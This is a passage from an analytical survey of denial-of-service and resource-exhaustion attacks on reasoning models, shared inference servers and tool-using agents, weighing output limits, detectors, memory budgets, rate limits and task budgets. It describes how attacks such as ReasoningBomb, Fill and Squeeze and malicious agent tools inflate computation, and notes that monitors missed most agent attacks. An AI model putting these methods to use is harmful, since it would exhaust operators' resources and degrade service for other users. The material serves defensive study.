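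Training or configuration can also make a model's replies shorter. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 averaged 2,222 tokens on AIME problems, while the other seven reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' tests averaged between 9,591 and 23,191. ReasoningBomb raised GPT-5's average to at most 9,746 tokens, and OverThink raised it to 11,301. Brevity clearly reduced the resources the attacks consumed, but only the tests' 64,000-token limit ruled out a much longer reply.

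Statistical stopping ends a reply when it shows signs of making no progress. Li and colleagues stopped replies that repeated the same four-token sequences too often, but this helped only slightly because the attacked replies repeated ideas in different words. They also tested a scheduler that gives each request a fixed number of tokens per turn, such as 1,024, and then sends it to the back of the queue. This limits the length of each turn, but the total length is unlimited unless the scheduler also ends the request after a set number of turns.

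Of these methods, only a fixed count guarantees a maximum. The others can still reduce average energy use and time, whereas a fixed count saves nothing on replies that end before they reach it.

### Detection compared with enforcement

An operator might prefer to detect malicious requests rather than limit everyone's. Liu and colleagues tested two filters around Qwen3-32B, an open model. One checked the prompt, using a statistical test for unnatural text and a second language model as a judge. The other had the judge read only the first 2,000 tokens of the reply, because generating the whole reply would use the computation the filter was meant to save. Together the filters caught every Engorgio prompt but only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's.

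The filters also flagged 1.1% of the replies to AIME problems, which is one reply out of 90 (30 problems run three times each), so they hardly distinguished the attack from legitimate math problems. This is not very surprising, because Qwen3-32B needed 12,662 tokens on average for an AIME problem, and after 2,000 tokens a reply to a hard question can look much like a reply to a malicious one.

Miao and colleagues had a judge read the model's complete reasoning. The judge missed up to 65.6% of the attacks, and a detector of literal repetition missed more than 95%. Both flagged attacks only after the model had finished, when an attacked request had typically used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. Such detection can help block an account that attacks repeatedly, but it does little to stop the first few requests.

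An output-token limit applies to every request, so it doesn't require distinguishing sponge examples from legitimate requests. However, it also cuts off legitimate replies that exceed the limit.

### What truncation costs

The figures from Liu and colleagues show only a small gap between demanding legitimate tasks and an attack. The ReasoningBomb column covers the version with prompts of up to 256 tokens.

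| Model | SimpleQA | AIME | ReasoningBomb | ReasoningBomb ÷ AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 3.1 |

The attack makes DeepSeek-R1's replies 27 times as long as its replies to a short factual question, but only a fifth longer than its replies to an AIME competition problem. A limit of 18,136 tokens, the model's average for AIME, would still allow the average attacked reply 84% of its original length, and it would cut off some legitimate solutions. A limit of 8,192 would more than halve the maximum length, but it is below the average AIME reply for every model in the table except GPT-5. Liu and colleagues say that providers often choose limits of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this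 reason.

A reasoning model writes its answer last, so a truncated reply is often useless to the user. In the Chatter Attack tests on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. Miao and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to replies that reached the limit before giving a valid answer. The operator still paid for the full length of those replies.

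A limit also burdens some users more than others. Even if it refused only one natural request in a thousand, the refusals would fall repeatedly on people with long proofs or large programs, while someone who asks for capital cities would never notice the limit. Separate limits for different kinds of work would be fairer, but an operator would then have to prevent attackers from choosing the most generous category, for instance by charging for it.

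### Who sets the limit and who pays

Commercial services let the caller set some of these limits. In their tests, Liu and colleagues set an output limit of 64,000 tokens and, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, a separate reasoning budget of 32,000. For GPT-5 they chose a reasoning level, which does not guarantee a maximum number of reasoning tokens.

A reasoning budget alone is not enough either. AutoDoS, an earlier attack in the same comparison, produced replies of 11,585 tokens on average, but only 1,187 tokens of reasoning. Nearly all the extra length was in the visible answer, which a reasoning budget does not limit.

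A limit chosen by the caller protects the caller's budget but not the provider, because an attacker will ask for the maximum, so the provider has to impose its own limit. On their test server, Miao and colleagues capped every request at 8,192 tokens on arrival, whatever the caller had asked for.

Where customers pay by the token, the output limit also caps the charge for a reply. Li and colleagues list a price of $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. At that price, a 300-token reply costs 0.3 cents and a 64,000-token reply costs 64 cents. Attackers who use their own accounts pay this charge, but the victim pays if they hide the malicious text in a document or code repository that the victim's model reads.

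Subscriptions shift the cost to the provider, because customers pay a flat fee and the quota usually counts messages rather than tokens. The most tokens one account can generate is then its message quota multiplied by the output limit. Liu and colleagues assume that a serious attacker will open several accounts.

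## Why limits on single requests do not protect shared servers and agents

A provider can limit the length of every reply and still run out of capacity, because a limit of C tokens on each of N requests allows N × C tokens in total. N can grow when many users, or one attacker with many accounts, send requests to the same server. It can also grow when an agent (a language model that uses software tools to do a job) makes many requests for a single task.

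### Memory that all users share

An accelerator works most efficiently when it processes many requests together. Older servers grouped requests into fixed batches, so every user in a batch waited for the longest reply. Modern serving software uses continuous batching. Each step adds one token to every running reply, and when a reply ends, a waiting request takes its place before the next step. A very long reply therefore occupies one place in the batch while shorter replies start and finish in the others.

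Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how much malicious requests slow a shared server for other users. They ran the model Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used serving package, and made 50 to 75% of the requests malicious with prompts that produce very long replies. Other users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

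Continuous batching shares out places in the batch, but all requests draw on one pool of memory for the KV cache. A request adds to the cache with every token and keeps that memory until it ends. When the pool is full, the server cannot admit new requests. By default, vLLM admits them in order of arrival, so one that needs more memory than is free also holds up smaller ones behind it. If the requests already running need more memory than the pool has, the server evicts one and later recomputes its cache entries.

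Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that fills this shared memory and keeps it nearly full. With ordinary text prompts, it raised the average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on Gemma3-12B. The paper reports these as slowdowns of 75 and 742 times compared with no attack. The third model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, slowed by a factor of 68.

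The introduction gives a different range, 20 to 280 times, for Fill and Squeeze compared with earlier attacks, but this depends heavily on which earlier attack is used. Compared with the most effective earlier attack on each model, the stronger version of Fill and Squeeze made the wait 20 times as long on Qwen, 10 times as long on Gemma and only 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek.

The DeepSeek result also shows that continuous batching isolates users from each other's long replies only until the server runs out of memory. In that test, ExtendAttack, an earlier method that only makes the model reason for longer, raised the average wait from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds and caused the server to evict requests 773 times.

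### The dispute over hard length limits

Fill and Squeeze had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which ran with a context window of 8,192 tokens. The average wait for the first token was 127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the strict length limit and to the model's tendency to end replies early. They tested only one limit, so their results cannot separate the two causes. The time per later token still rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds, an increase of about two thirds, although they describe the remaining slowdown as minimal.

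They nevertheless argue against relying on hard limits in the long run. Developers are extending context windows to a million tokens or more so that models can work on whole code repositories or large document collections, and a strict limit would make them much less useful for such work.

This is a good argument against a low limit, but an operator can raise the limit and still guarantee that the cache fits in memory. If a server runs at most B requests at once and each may hold at most L tokens, counting prompt and reply together, the cache never holds more than B × L tokens. With 16 requests of 8,192 tokens, a server with room for 131,072 tokens never has to evict a request for lack of memory. If the operator raises the limit to 32,768 tokens, the same memory can hold only four requests of that length. Longer contexts therefore require either more memory or fewer simultaneous requests.

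SGLang, another serving package, reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it can stop admitting requests while physical memory is still free. Wang and colleagues found that reserving memory this way made some simpler attacks more effective. On Gemma, an earlier attack that only produces long replies caused an average wait of 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

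The product B × L also doesn't limit how many of the B places one customer can take, so an attacker could occupy all of them with requests that respect the limit. Wang and colleagues suggest a memory quota for each customer, set low enough that no single customer can fill the cache. But a quota for each account is easy to evade with several accounts, so the provider must either identify the customer behind them or limit the total. Wang and colleagues also suggest letting small requests pass a large one that is waiting for memory, though a scheduler that favors small requests too strongly could leave legitimate users with long documents waiting indefinitely. More hardware also helps, and the server withstood an attack of fixed strength when spread over eight GPUs.

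### Token buckets and a budget for everyone

Servers usually limit request rates with a token bucket, in which tokens are permits rather than pieces of text. Suppose a bucket holds up to five permits and gains one every two seconds. Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A user who has been idle can send five requests at once and then one every two seconds, so the server accepts at most 5 + 30 = 35 requests in any minute. In general, a bucket that holds up to b permits and gains r per second allows at most b + rW requests in W seconds.

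In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested token buckets against an attack that no limit on single requests would stop. In the system they studied, a small image classifier on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the picture to a larger model in the cloud. Slight changes to the pictures made the small model less confident and raised the share sent to the cloud from 46% to 99.9%. Each of those requests used no more computation than an ordinary cloud request, and the attackers sent no more pictures than before.

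The cloud model could process about 36.5 pictures per second. With 50 users each submitting one picture per second, it normally received 23, or 63% of its capacity. When half the users were attackers, it received 36.5, or all of it. Waiting time rises much faster than load near full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is

ρ / (μ(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and ρ is the fraction of that capacity in use. For this server, the formula gives 47 milliseconds at 63% load and 364 at 93%. In the researchers' simulation, which used processing times measured on an Nvidia A100, the 99th-percentile delay rose from 166 milliseconds to 1,737. It went little higher under heavier attacks because the queue had only 64 places, and 64 pictures at 27.4 milliseconds each take 1.75 seconds. Beyond that point, the server turned requests away.

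Gu and colleagues' defense, Bounded Escalation, gives each user a bucket of five permits that refills at 0.69 permits per second. It also reserves half the queue for authenticated users (those who have proved their identity) and serves them first. An optional global bucket limits all unauthenticated users together. In the results below, the 25 attackers used 250 identities between them.

| Defense | 99th-percentile delay, authenticated users (ms) | 99th-percentile delay, all legitimate users (ms) | Legitimate unauthenticated requests refused |
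|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Bucket for each user only | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global bucket | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

The individual buckets barely helped because each false identity sent only one cloud request every ten seconds, far below its limit. Together, the 250 buckets would have admitted up to 11,600 requests in a minute, but the server could process only 2,190. The global bucket, with a depth of 20 and a refill rate of 14.95 per second, admits at most 917 requests in a minute, regardless of the number of identities.

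The token bucket refuses so many legitimate requests because it does not distinguish them from malicious ones. Unauthenticated legitimate users sent about 6 cloud requests per second, and attackers sent 25. A bucket that admits 14.95 of those 31 refuses about 52%, which is almost exactly what the simulation found. By the same arithmetic, a refill rate of 25 per second would refuse about 19% and leave the server 84% busy. Gu and colleagues also tried other rates, some of which refused fewer legitimate requests than their main setting.

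The 85-millisecond delay applies only to requests the cloud accepted. For the rest, users received the small model's answer, which was already available. The researchers estimate that this lowered accuracy across all legitimate requests from 89.7% to 85.5%. That loss is tolerable for a photo classifier, but the approach depends on having a usable answer to fall back on.

### Work that a full queue throws away

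In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, a detector may send each vehicle it finds to a license-plate reader and each person to a face-recognition model. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked such pipelines by making the detector report objects that lead to the branch that requires the most computation. The largest increase in computation they reported, 2,407-fold, came from a pipeline whose models they had not fully trained. They also built a more realistic traffic pipeline from trained models and tested defenses on it.

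The pipeline ran its plate reader 6 times for ten ordinary pictures and 9,315 times for ten attacked ones. Throughput fell from 0.578 pictures per second to 0.006. This drop was measured on the undefended pipeline, although the abstract presents it as one of the outcomes under defenses. Combining a higher confidence threshold with batch processing raised throughput only to 0.018 pictures per second.

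Li and colleagues then limited the queues between models to 100 items and discarded whatever arrived when a queue was full. Throughput recovered to between 0.291 and 0.396 pictures per second, or 50 to 69% of normal, but the pipeline discarded 96.1 to 96.7% of the detections meant for the plate reader. With ordinary pictures, the same queues discarded nothing.

They conclude that a traffic system in this state would miss about 96% of passing vehicles. The experiment does not establish this, because every picture in it was an attacked one and nearly all the discarded detections must have been false. They did not count the real vehicles lost or test the short queues on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. The risk is still serious, because a queue that discards items only by order of arrival does nothing to keep detections of real vehicles, and to an operator who watches only throughput,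 the system would appear to have largely recovered.

A limit on each picture would help, though it cannot protect the whole pipeline by itself. In a separate test without short queues, one attacked picture among a hundred roughly halved throughput, from 0.662 to 0.319 pictures per second. If each picture could send at most ten vehicles to the plate reader, the attacked picture would add ten items instead of nearly a thousand. The plate reader might miss real vehicles in that picture, but the other 99 pictures would be largely unaffected. Defending against a sustained attack would still require a budget for the plate reader as a whole. Li and colleagues propose such budgets, based on each branch's normal share of the work, so that an attack would show up as an exceeded quota, but they have not tested them.

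### Agents that obey the limit on every turn

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a request to a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The output-token limit applies to each turn separately, so n turns with a limit of M tokens each can produce n × M tokens. An agent that makes 30 calls and writes 2,000 tokens for each produces 60,000 tokens without exceeding a limit of 2,000 per turn.

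The model also has to reread its earlier output. If all the text stays in the conversation, the model rereads 2,000 tokens on the second call, 4,000 on the third, and 58,000 on the thirtieth. The whole task adds up to 870,000 input tokens, more than 14 times the output. Providers can cache repeated text and charge less for it, but the text still occupies memory.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this structure with a malicious tool that requires a series of long, unnecessary steps from the agent before the tool returns the correct result. Although each turn was limited to 16,384 tokens, average output per task rose from 87–1,298 tokens to 57,255–90,298 tokens across six models and two collections of tasks, with a largest increase of 658-fold. The agents still completed most tasks correctly, and automated monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks because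 each call looked like a necessary part of the job.

With 25 tasks running at once, the attack raised peak KV cache use from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and it also slowed other users' ordinary workload on the same server to about half its normal speed.

These experiments used a simulated agent and simple tasks that needed only one tool. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using a malicious add-on and three commercial models. The attack used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as a normal request. The increase was much smaller than in the simulation, partly because the models often wrote short scripts to produce the required text instead of generating it themselves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest attack raised input from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens, while output rose only from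 267 to 1,273. At list prices, the bill grew from about 2 cents to 29 cents, and a limit on output tokens would hardly have reduced it.

### A budget for the whole task

A task budget limits the total resources an agent uses across its turns, including input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, time and money. In the example of 30 calls, a budget of 20,000 output tokens would end the task after ten. To stay within the budget, the software that runs the agent has to check before each call that enough remains for the longest possible reply. If only 1,500 tokens remain, it can lower the limit for that call to 1,500 or stop. The same budget has to cover any agents that the first one starts, or their use can push the total up again.

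Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and tool calls for whole sessions. The limits bounded the cost, but the attack still succeeded on most models by using as much of the allowance as it could. The researchers regard this as a weakness, since the limits neither detect nor prevent the abuse. But the limits still serve an operator who wants a known maximum bill. The researchers class the problem as "unbounded consumption", an entry in a 2025 list of language-model risks from the software-security organization OWASP.

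Choosing the size of the budget is difficult. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a cap of 10,000 output tokens would have been more than seven times the highest normal average and would have cut the average attack to between a sixth and a ninth of its length. But an agent that repairs a large program may legitimately need far more. Stopping it halfway also wastes the computation it has already done, whereas rejecting a request before processing it wastes almost nothing. An operator can reduce this waste by saving the agent's progress and asking the user to approve a larger budget before the current one runs out. The request should show how much the task has used so far, because the user cannot tell from a correct final answer that a tool has made the work hundreds of times longer.
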